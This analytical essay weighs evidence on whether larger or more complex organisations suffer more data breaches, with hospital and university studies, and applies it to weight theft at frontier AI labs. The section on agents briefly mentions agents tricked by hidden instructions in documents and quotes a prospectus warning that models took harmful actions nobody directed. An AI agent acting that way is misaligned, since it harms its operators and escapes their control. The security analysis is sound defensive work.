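Data on hospital breaches is more complete than most breach data because American hospitals must report breaches of patient information to the Department of Health and Human Services. The department publishes details of breaches that affect more than 500 people, as Dolezel, Beauvais and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches*.

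A breach at a small hospital is more likely to fall below that threshold. If an employee loses a laptop holding 2% of the hospital's patient records, a hospital with 15,000 patients loses 300 records and stays off the public list, while one with 150,000 patients loses 3,000 and appears on it. Mandatory reporting therefore removes only part of the reporting filter.

Dolezel and colleagues used 2022 data on 1,032 American counties to predict which had at least one hospital breach. The strongest predictor was inpatient workload, which combines how many beds are occupied with how ill the patients are. The next two were whether the county had a medical center and whether it had a pediatric trauma center. Workload mostly reflects size, while specialized centers suggest complexity, so both seem to matter. But a county with several hospitals has several chances of a breach, and county data can't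 show which hospital was breached.

The link between hospital size and breaches is less settled than the table above suggests. Dolezel and colleagues cite a study by Angst and colleagues that found more breaches at smaller and nonacademic hospitals, and a later review that found more reported breaches at larger organizations.

### Complexity in hospital groups

More than 65% of American hospitals belong to a group that owns several. In *Data Breaches in Multihospital Systems*, Tanriverdi, Kwon and Im (2020) studied 446 of these groups from 2009 to 2017 (3,823 yearly observations). They tested four kinds of complexity: the variety of care that member hospitals offer, their outside collaborations, their internal software and their software links to other organizations. The results supported their hypothesis that all four increase breaches, and the idea that a group can prevent some breaches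 by using the same security products at all its hospitals.

In later work on 445 groups, the same researchers distinguished complicated organizations from complex ones. According to *‘Good Complexity’ Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure*, an article from Tanriverdi's business school, a complicated organization has many parts that share information in structured ways, while the parts of a complex one share it through unstructured, improvised arrangements, as often happens after a merger.

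The number of connections shows why the distinction could matter. If each of $n$ hospitals exchanges records through one central database, the group has $n$ connections to secure. If every pair of hospitals makes its own arrangement, it has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A group of 20 hospitals would have 20 connections if each linked to a central database, and 190 if each linked directly to every other. With 40 hospitals, the numbers would be 40 and 780. The attack surface can therefore grow in proportion to an organization's size or roughly with the square of its size, depending on how its parts are connected.

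The measured effect is much smaller. Groups with the greatest variety of referrals between hospitals were 29% more likely than average to have a breach, so if the average group had a 10% chance, theirs would be about 13%. If breaches rise with size at the exponent of 0.6 that Wheatley and colleagues found among listed companies, an organization only about 1.5 times as large as another would have 29% more breaches. This kind of complexity alone therefore can't explain the much larger gaps between small and large firms in public records. Other kinds may add to the effect, since Tanriverdi also found more breaches in groups that offered many types of medical service and in those that left strategic decisions to individual hospitals.

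Shared data platforms, such as a central data warehouse, were associated with up to 47% fewer breaches in the most complicated groups. Groups that build such platforms may also be richer or better managed, so the platforms may not explain the whole difference. A central warehouse also holds more records in one place, which could make a breach worse.

### Breaches around hospital mergers

A merger can make an organization more complex within months, which gives researchers something close to an experiment. In the working paper *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, Clement (2023) compared hospitals whose deals closed at a given time with hospitals whose deals closed at least two years later. Comparing them with hospitals that never merge would be misleading, because buyers choose their targets for reasons that may also affect security.

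Clement matched merger records to breaches reported to the government between 2010 and 2022, and examined the year before and the year after each deal closed. The method, stacked difference-in-differences, makes this comparison separately for each deal and then pools the results. It assumes that the timing of deals is close to random and that the two groups' breach rates would have followed the same trend if nobody had merged.

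| Type of breach | Hospitals merging later | Hospitals merging now | Estimated effect of the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.22% | 6.06% | 4.2 points |
| Hacking | 0.52% | 2.60% | 3.6 points |
| Hacking reported before closing | 0.14% | 1.41% | 2.0 points |
| Hacking reported after closing | 0.38% | 1.19% | 1.6 points |
| Misconduct | 2.70% | 3.46% | 0.6 points |

The estimated effects differ from the raw gaps between the columns because the model adjusts for lasting differences between hospitals and for changes over time. The effect on all breaches is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 7.3 points. The effect on misconduct could easily be due to chance. Misconduct here includes lost devices and careless disposal of records as well as deliberate abuse.

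About 55% of the rise in hacking came before the deals closed, when the hospitals would still have been running separate computer systems. Several possible explanations do not require complex technology. Clement suggests that news of a merger attracts criminals, since a hospital that can afford to buy another can probably afford a ransom. The deal may also distract the IT staff, the target's technology chief may expect to lose the job and stop fixing problems, and intruders may steal passwords from the outside firms that inspect the target's systems.

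Clement attributes the rise after closing to the difficulty of joining incompatible systems, but the evidence is mainly the timing. Criminals who learned of a deal from the news would still be interested after it closed. Hospitals also take time to find and report breaches, so some of those reported after closing probably began before it. Integration is also slow. Clement cites research in which only a third of acquired hospitals had installed the buyer's medical records system within three years. A better test would compare mergers between hospitals that already used the same records system with mergers between hospitals that didn't.

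The separate results for buyers and the hospitals they bought also fit poorly with the idea that joining systems is the main problem. Clement found that breaches rose by 3.3 points at buyers, but the 1.3-point rise at acquired hospitals wasn't statistically significant. One might expect the larger rise at the acquired hospitals, since they usually have to replace their systems.

Some of the increase before closing could come from lawyers insisting that hospitals report old breaches before a deal. Clement's best evidence against this is that ransomware, which is hard to conceal, accounts for over a third of the increase. Clement also claims that ransomware rose more before closing than after, but the paper's estimates don't support this. In one version of the model, ransomware rose 0.7 points in both periods, and in the other it rose 0.8 points before closing and 0.9 after.

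The comparison group may make the total effect look too small. Google search interest in the hospitals peaked a median of 17 months before their deals closed. By the end of the period, some hospitals in the comparison group were only a year from closing their own deals, so criminals may already have read about those deals.

Of the hospital and university studies, this one comes closest to showing cause and effect. It gives fairly good evidence that a merger raises the risk of a breach, but much weaker evidence that complexity is the reason.

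### Central control and shared software

Some universities have one IT office that makes decisions for everyone, while others let each department buy and run its own systems. *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017) found fewer breaches at American universities with centralized IT decisions. The benefit was larger at universities with more sophisticated systems. Maryland Smith (2020), the business school where Huang and Lucas work, reports that the study covered 504 institutions over four years, and that those with a mix of platforms, applications and suppliers appeared to gain the most.

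This fits the idea that disorder does more harm than size, because a large university can centralize its decisions without becoming smaller. But universities choose whether to centralize, and one whose leaders take security seriously may both centralize its IT and protect it better in other ways. Liu and colleagues corrected for this kind of self-selection when they studied universities that outsourced their security, and still found that they were less likely to be breached. That correction does not account for the choice to centralize.

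Using the same software everywhere also carries risk. Marti (2024) matched data on healthcare providers' technology to their breaches and found that hospitals using a vulnerable product had more breaches. Sharing a technology supplier with other large providers also raised a hospital's risk. One plausible reason is that criminals put more effort into attacking a product that gives access to many large hospitals at once. Hospitals didn't seem to consider security when choosing products. They mostly followed their purchasing groups or the local market leaders.

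Shared systems can also spread the damage from one breach across many sites. In September 2020, according to Clement, a ransomware attack on the hospital chain Universal Health Services disrupted about 400 facilities and cut off access to medical records. Four hundred independent clinics would probably have had more breaches in total, but one intruder could not have disrupted them all in the same week.

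### What else complexity measures may capture

A sceptic could argue that these studies still measure size under another name. A group with 50 hospitals will usually offer more kinds of care and have more outside partners than a group with three, so a count of services or partners is partly a count of hospitals. Researchers can put both size and complexity into a statistical model, but the model has trouble separating them when they rise together. If the correlation between them is 0.9, the standard error of each estimated effect is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were unrelated:

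$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-0.9^2}} \approx 2.3$$

Complex organizations may also be better known, which could attract attackers. The rise in hacking before mergers closed supports this explanation, but Clement's results for publicly traded hospitals count against it. These hospitals are probably more visible than private ones, yet breaches rose less in mergers involving them, and in some cases fell. Clement attributes this to better management and closer supervision.

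Reporting could distort the results in either direction. Hospital groups with many outside partners may report more breaches because more people can notice them. But intruders may also be harder to find among many interconnected old systems. In one healthcare case that Dolezel and colleagues mention, attackers exploited a system for more than seven years before anyone detected them. If complexity hides breaches, its true effect is larger than these studies found. A central IT office should also notice more breaches than scattered departments would, so the university study may understate the benefit of central control.

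### Keeping up with repairs

Complexity could also raise risk by giving an organization more security flaws to fix. Remediation capacity, the number of known flaws an organization can fix in a given time, matters more now because exploiting such flaws has become the most common way into an organization. It was the entry method in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, while abuse of passwords and other credentials fell to 13%.

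CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of security flaws that attackers are known to have used. Verizon found that organizations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organization had 50% more of these flaws to fix.

The figures suggest that organizations' capacity to fix flaws hardly changed while the number of flaws grew. An organization that had 100 such flaws in the earlier year and fixed 38% of them would have fixed 38. With 50% more flaws, or 150, and a rate of 26%, it would have fixed 39. This calculation is rough, because the 50% increase describes the median organization and the other percentages may not.

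Verizon's headline figures don't show whether large organizations fix a greater share of their flaws than small ones. Even if large organizations do, they could still have more flaws open. If both fix 26%, an organization with 10 flaws leaves about 7 open and one with 100 leaves 74. The larger organization would have to fix 93% to leave only 7.

Speed works in the same way. The average number of flaws open at any moment is

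$$\text{open flaws} = \text{new flaws per day} \times \text{average days each stays open}$$

If each security flaw takes 60 days to patch, a firm with 12 new flaws a year has about 2 unpatched at a time, and a firm with 120 has about 20. The second firm would have to patch each flaw in 6 days to have as few unpatched as the first. The variety of equipment and software matters more here than the number of employees. A company with 10,000 identical laptops may need to test a patch only once before installing it everywhere, whereas a hospital group with 30 kinds of medical equipment may need to test it 30 times and wait for several manufacturers.

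Counting only "fully" completed fixes also makes large organizations look worse. Suppose a fix counts only when it reaches every affected device, and each device has a 99% chance of receiving it on time. An organization with 10 devices would then complete 90% of its fixes on time, and one with 1,000 would complete almost none. The larger organization isn't necessarily careless, since about 99% of devices are protected in both organizations.

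Some repairs are also ones an organization can't make itself because they belong to its suppliers, though it can complain or change suppliers. In Cyentia's data, suppliers play a larger part in large companies' incidents than in smaller companies'. Verizon reports that breaches involving a third party rose by 60% in a year, to 48% of the total. Only 23% of third-party organizations completely fixed missing or badly configured two-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. For weak passwords and excessive permissions, it took almost eight months to resolve half the problems.

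### Attack paths and separation

An intruder often gets in through an ordinary employee's account or laptop, which rarely has access to what the intruder wants to steal. The intruder then looks for an attack path, a chain of steps leading to something more valuable. For example, a receptionist's computer might hold a saved password for a shared server, where an administrator might have logged in and left credentials behind. Those credentials could let the intruder control the accounts of the whole organization.

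More employees mean more starting points, but a starting point is dangerous only if a path leads from it to something valuable. Suppose a company keeps a secret on a system that 50 accounts can use. Every account in the company has a 0.1% yearly chance of falling to an intruder, independently of the others. If one of the 50 falls, the intruder gets the secret. If any other account falls, the intruder has a chance $q$ of finding a path to the secret. With $N$ accounts in total, the yearly chance of losing the secret is

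$$1-(1-0.001)^{50}\,(1-0.001q)^{N-50}$$

| Accounts in the company | No path from other accounts ($q$ = 0) | Well separated ($q$ = 1%) | Poorly separated ($q$ = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.9% | 5.3% | 24% |
| 5,000 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 92% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 42% | over 99.9% |

Growing from 500 accounts to 5,000 raises the risk from about one in four to near certainty if separation is poor, but adds only about four percentage points if it is good. A well-separated company with 5,000 accounts is safer than a poorly separated one with 500. The barrier must still get stronger as the company grows, because even a 1% chance of crossing it adds up over 50,000 accounts.

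These numbers are invented, and real intrusions aren't independent. A criminal who finds one path can use it again from other accounts, and a single flaw in common software may expose thousands of accounts at once.

Separation is compatible with the central control that seemed to help universities. One IT office can set the same rules for 20 hospitals without letting an account at one hospital open the records of another. But the office's administrators, backup systems and update software often need access to every hospital. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account or one of these systems can therefore reach all the hospitals, and each new hospital under the same administrators adds to what a single stolen account could expose.

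## How far the evidence applies to frontier AI labs

Frontier labs are hard to place in the size groups that breach researchers use. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees but takes in as much money as firms with well over 100,000. The attackers with the strongest motive to steal a lab's model weights are probably intelligence services, which breach data covers poorly. The general evidence is therefore a reasonable guide to how often a growing lab will suffer an ordinary compromise, such as a stolen password or an extortion attempt, but a much poorer guide to whether growth makes the weights easier to steal.

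### Anthropic's place by revenue and headcount

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed its finances in the prospectus for its initial public offering. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives its revenue for 2023 to 2025, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives it for the first nine months of 2026. The company has moved up one of the Cyentia Institute's revenue tiers each year.

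| Year | Revenue | Cyentia tier | Chance of an incident, relative to the median | Multiple (incidents relative to number of firms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $10 million to $100 million | 0.67 | 2.1 |
| 2024 | $386 million | $100 million to $1 billion | 0.80 | 7.2 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.20 | 32 |
| 2026, first nine months | $33 billion | $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.49 | 77 |

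The last two columns use the latest figures for every year, so they reflect only Anthropic's move up the tiers. That move corresponds to a 3.7-fold rise in the yearly chance of an incident, or a 37-fold rise in the number of incidents per firm. The 3.7-fold figure probably understates the change, because its denominator leaves out firms that never had a recorded incident. Cyentia's 2022 edition put the yearly chance of a recorded incident at 14% to 22% for companies in Anthropic's current tier.

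Risk also varies by industry, and Cyentia puts the information sector at 1.55 times the median sector. Multiplying 1.55 by 2.49 would not show that Anthropic has 3.9 times the usual risk, because the two figures have different benchmarks. If information companies tend to be larger than others, the product would also count part of the effect of size twice.

By headcount, Anthropic and OpenAI both once counted as small under Verizon's definition, which is fewer than 1,000 employees. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, gave figures, apparently from 2023, of 300 employees at Anthropic and 770 at OpenAI. Anthropic has since grown to more than five times Verizon's threshold. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports from the company's prospectus that it had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, and $35 billion in revenue over the previous twelve months. Epoch AI, which tracks AI companies,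 warns that staff counts for both labs appear only sporadically and are hard to verify. The prospectus figure is probably more reliable than the earlier ones, because a company can be sued for false statements to investors.

Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion with 5,300 people is $6.6 million per employee. An ordinary firm with revenue of $200,000 per employee would need 175,000 people to bring in as much. With 5,300 people, it would bring in about $1.1 billion, near the bottom of the $1 billion to $10 billion tier, where the relative chance of an incident is 1.20, compared with 2.49 for a firm with $35 billion in revenue.

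The choice of measure matters even more for the effect of growth. Since 2023, Anthropic's revenue has grown about 850-fold and its headcount about 18-fold. If incidents rise with size to the power of 0.6, then

- by revenue, incidents would have risen about 57-fold
- by headcount, they would have risen about 5.6-fold

Neither number can be trusted closely. The exponent comes from comparing different companies at a single point in time, and most companies with tens of billions in revenue took decades to get there. A company that got there in three years has had less time to build its defences but has fewer old systems to protect.

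### Agents with access

Headcount no longer approximates the number of users with access to a lab's systems when the lab gives much of its work to AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms, which is nearly six for each employee.

An agent poses different risks from an employee. A lab can give an agent access to a single folder, record everything it does and shut it down an hour later. Nobody can bribe it or recruit it to work for a competitor. But an attacker may be able to trick an agent with instructions hidden in a document, and thousands of agents running the same model may fall for the same trick. The formulas for the risk from many employees assume that each one fails independently, which is a worse assumption for copies of one model than for people.

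Agents may also do damage without an outside attacker. In the first risk factor in the prospectus, quoted by Mint, Anthropic warns that its models have behaved in unintended ways and may do so again, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed". None of the insider surveys has a category for an agent that misuses its access, which is neither malicious in the surveys' sense, nor a careless employee, nor an outsider with a stolen password. Verizon expects agents to work through the accounts that software uses, so it advises companies to pay special attention to those accounts.

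The amount of software is growing faster than the number of people responsible for it. Mint reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If the rate of security flaws per line had stayed the same, the average engineer would be adding 45 times as many flaws per day, but the rate may well have changed because models can also look for flaws. Anthropic presents these figures to investors as evidence of productivity, but they could equally measure how fast its attack surface is growing.

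### Who would steal model weights

RAND, an American research organization, set out the range of possible attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It distinguishes five levels of capability:

1. Amateurs
2. Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders
4. Standard operations by leading state cyber units
5. Operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority

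RAND pairs each level of attacker with the security a lab would need to resist it. The datasets on breaches and company size mostly cover attackers at the first three levels. In Verizon's 2026 data, state-affiliated attackers were involved in close to 15% of breaches, and organized criminals carried out most of the rest.

The share of breaches in which Verizon identifies espionage as a motive varies enormously:

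| Industry or region | Breaches with an espionage motive |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2% |
| Finance and insurance | 3% |
| Professional services | 5% |
| Information | 16% |
| Public administration | 33% |
| Utilities | 71% |
| North America | 3% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 27% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 36% |

The information sector is probably the closest match for a lab, though some labs might count as professional services. The North American figure is a share of breaches rather than a rate, so it is weak reassurance for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both American. North America also has far more recorded extortion cases, which lower the share of every other kind of breach. Verizon says the Asian figure is high partly because of which organizations there send it data.

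American technology companies do lose secrets to spies. Verizon's review of the year describes how a state-backed group kept long-term access to the systems where F5, a maker of networking products, develops its software. The group took source code and details of security flaws that F5 had not yet made public. This is a closer parallel to the theft of model weights than a stolen customer list would be, because the group copied valuable technology.

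The comparison between small and large organizations is almost no use for understanding espionage. Verizon seems to know a victim's size mainly in extortion cases, so its counts by size leave out nearly all espionage cases. They can't show whether spies prefer large organizations, small ones, or whichever has the secret they want.

Public records have a similar gap. The Cyentia Institute acknowledges that these records underrepresent incidents that have no immediate visible effect or don't trigger disclosure laws, and a quiet theft of model weights could fit both descriptions.

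A study of ordinary crime could miss the added risk that large labs face from state attacks, as an invented example shows. Suppose a small lab faces 100 criminal attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success. A large lab faces 1,000, but its better defences cut the chance to 0.01%. Each lab then has a 9.5% yearly chance of a successful criminal attack, so size appears to make no difference. If the large lab also attracts two state operations a year, each with a 10% chance of success, and the small lab attracts none, the large lab's total risk is about 27%. That is nearly three times the small lab's risk, even though the large lab's defences against criminals kept pace with its growth.

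The number of state operations against a lab is unlikely to grow smoothly with its revenue or headcount. A state may ignore a lab until its models are worth stealing, then assign a team to it within months. A 300-person lab with the world's best model could be a more attractive target than a 100,000-person company with an ordinary one.

### Why one successful copy is enough

Copying 1% of a hospital's patient records does perhaps 1% of the possible harm, but a thief who copies a complete set of model weights has the whole asset. The whole organization's risk of a breach therefore matters more to a lab's owner than the breach rate per employee.

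A government worried about advanced models reaching a hostile state has a somewhat different problem, since it has several labs to consider. Suppose five labs have equally good models and each has a 3% yearly chance of losing its weights. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1-0.97^5 \approx 14\%$$

If the five labs merged and risk grew as headcount to the power of 0.6, the combined lab would have a risk of about 7.9%. It would be more than twice as likely to lose its weights as any one of the original five, but a thief would have one target instead of five. The government would benefit from the lower risk per employee at a large lab. This benefit depends on the models being close substitutes, and on the exponent applying to weight theft, which nobody has shown.

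Weights also lose value as better models appear. With a constant 3% yearly risk, the chance of losing them over five years is again 14%, but a model stolen in its fifth year may be worth little. The risk matters most during the months when a model is ahead of what others can build or download. A lab that releases several models a year has a new set of weights to protect each time, often while its staff are busy with the next model.

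Some rivals may not need the weights, because they can train their own model on the answers of a better one. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers violating its terms of service, and considers it likely that these include other AI labs doing this kind of training. That share of revenue for the first nine months would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, though an unknown part comes from other violations. Such copying may reduce the incentive to steal weights, but it also suggests that some companies will pay large sums for part of what a thief would get. Exposure to this copying grows with the number of customers, a measure of size that none of the breach studies uses.

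### Leaked keys and known thefts

The most direct evidence on AI companies comes from Wiz's *Exposure Report*, which looked for passwords, access keys and similar credentials leaked on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It covered the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms. Wiz, which sells cloud security products, published the study in November 2025, according to SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025). Its researchers searched the companies' own pages, older versions and deleted copies of code, and the personal pages of people who seemed to work there.

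Wiz found verified leaks at 65% of the companies, excluding the few with no GitHub presence. The companies with leaks were together worth more than $400 billion. The study doesn't show that anyone else found or used the credentials, so these were exposures rather than breaches. A credential from one unnamed company gave access to about 1,000 private models, and other credentials exposed the training data for many private models. Access to private models comes close to the loss of model weights, although a private model can be a small experiment as well as a company's main product.

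Wiz concludes that leaks are preventable and "not an inevitable artifact of scale". The smallest company with a leak had no public repositories and 14 members on GitHub, while the largest company without a leak had 60 public repositories and 28 members. Wiz thinks the larger company probably manages its secrets well.

The same two facts support a less hopeful reading. If the largest company without a leak had only 28 members, then every company with a larger GitHub footprint had leaked something. Wiz doesn't give the number of companies above that line, but the pattern is what one would expect if each additional person brought some chance of a mistake. With an independent 5% chance per person, the chance of at least one leak would be

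- 14 people: 51%
- 28 people: 76%
- 200 people: over 99.9%

A careful company could lower the 5%, so both readings may be partly right. The GitHub footprint is also an imperfect measure of size, since a large lab may publish less code than a small one. The study's thorough search would also find more at companies with more people to examine.

Almost half of Wiz's attempts to tell companies about their leaks either failed to reach them or got no reply, and many companies had no official channel for such reports. A large lab would probably have somebody assigned to read them. Most of the companies on the list are not frontier labs, and Google and Meta are missing because they aren't private, so the 65% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for the companies with the most valuable weights.

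Only a few thefts from frontier labs are publicly known. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. According to the newspaper, the intruder didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, and executives told staff in April 2023 but decided against a public announcement because no customer or partner information had been stolen. By Pasricha's figures, OpenAI had fewer than 1,000 employees at the time. A list of breaches at small organizations compiled from public reports in 2023 would have missed this one.

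The best-known insider case happened at Google, one of the world's largest companies. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, with stealing confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files described the systems for training and running models and did not contain model weights.

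The two cases show that both a small lab and a giant company have lost technical secrets, the first to an outsider and the second to an insider. They also show that more than a year can pass between a theft and its public disclosure. Two cases can't show which size is safer, especially when one became public through a newspaper and the other through a prosecution.

### What a record without weight thefts can show

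Suppose that ten labs go five years without a confirmed theft of weights. That gives 50 lab-years of experience, which sounds like a good record. The highest yearly risk $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with it, at the 95% confidence level, comes from asking what risk would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no thefts:

$$(1-p)^{50}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 5.8\%$$

The true risk for each lab could be anywhere from zero to 5.8% a year. At 5.8%, a lab would have about a 26% chance of losing its weights at least once in five years.

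This assumes that somebody discovers and confirms every theft. If the chance of that is only $d$, then $p$ in the formula becomes $pd$, and the upper bound grows:

| Share of thefts that become known | Upper bound on the yearly risk per lab |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 10% | 58% |

Espionage is the kind of intrusion most likely to stay hidden, so the lower rows are plausible, though nobody knows which row is right. If each theft had a 10% chance of being discovered, the record would be compatible with the average lab having its weights stolen every other year.

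Comparing labs by size is even harder. If five of the ten labs are large and five are small, each group has 25 lab-years. Suppose the yearly risk of theft is 10% at each large lab and 1% at each small one. Even with perfect detection, there would be a 7% chance of seeing no thefts at the large labs and a 78% chance of seeing none at the small ones. The record could therefore show no thefts in either group despite a tenfold difference in risk. If half of thefts stayed hidden, the chance of seeing none at the large labs would rise to 28%.

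One confirmed theft would still leave each lab's yearly risk very uncertain. If there were one theft in 50 lab-years and detection were perfect, the risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 9%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 lab-years without a theft, or thirty years for ten labs.

The calculation also counts every year equally. In 2023, Anthropic had 300 employees and $41 million in revenue, and its weights were worth far less to a thief than its current ones. Its early years without a theft are therefore weak evidence about its present risk, and dropping them would leave even fewer lab-years to analyze.

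### Whether defence can keep up with growth

The first argument that large labs are safer is that they can spend more on security. Security budgets average 0.69% of revenue in the survey by IANS and Artico Search. At that rate, Anthropic's budget would have been about $280,000 in 2023, less than a third of the cost of keeping one analyst on duty around the clock. With $35 billion in revenue, it would be about $240 million. If 37% of that paid for staff at $500,000 each, Anthropic could employ nearly 180 security people, or 34 for every 1,000 employees, compared with the rough estimates of 1 to 4 for ordinary companies.

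These are illustrations, not Anthropic's actual budgets. The 2023 figure is too pessimistic, since a young lab can spend investors' money as well as revenue. Because a lab's income has grown so much faster than its workforce, it can pay for defences that a normal company of 5,300 people could not afford. Many of the costs of guarding weights, such as specialized hardware and isolated systems, also depend more on the weights than on the number of employees. thezvi reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026.

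The opposing case is mostly about speed. A company can approve a budget in a day, but hiring good security staff, rebuilding old systems and persuading busy researchers to accept restrictions takes much longer. At least 94% of Anthropic's current employees must have joined since it had 300. If one new employee in 10,000 arrives intending to steal, there is a 39% chance that 5,000 new employees include at least one such person. Some applicants use false identities. According to Verizon, Amazon said it had stopped more than 1,800 attempts by North Korean workers to get remote jobs there.

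Growth also spreads a lab's work across more suppliers. Anthropic's commitments include $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's, along with up to $86 billion to rent chips from two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. A model's weights have to be on the machines that run it. If all five providers held the weights, and each added an independent 1% yearly chance of theft, the combined yearly chance would be 4.9%. Labs can encrypt weights and keep the newest ones at fewer sites, but customer demand pushes them to use more sites.

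Wiz's researchers, quoted by SecureWorld, argue that rapid AI development "can easily outpace security controls" if organizations aren't vigilant. The leaks they found make this plausible for AI companies in general. They are weaker evidence about the largest labs' best-protected systems, which may be far better guarded than an employee's GitHub page.

The outcome probably depends on how well a lab separates its weights from the rest of its systems, and many organizations separate their critical systems poorly. Verizon cites assessments that found that at 16% of organizations, an intruder with an ordinary account had at least about an 80% chance of taking over a key administrator's account or system. At a lab with this weakness, more security staff would not offset the added risk from a larger workforce until someone closed the paths from ordinary accounts to administrator access.

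A lab could test the two views on itself by counting each year the people, agents and outside sites that can reach its newest weights. If 50 people could copy the weights when the lab had 300 employees, and access has grown in proportion to the workforce, about 880 people can copy them at 5,300 employees. The security team would then have to cut the risk per person by about 94% to keep the total risk from insiders constant. This estimate leaves out any risk from agents and the greater interest of foreign states.
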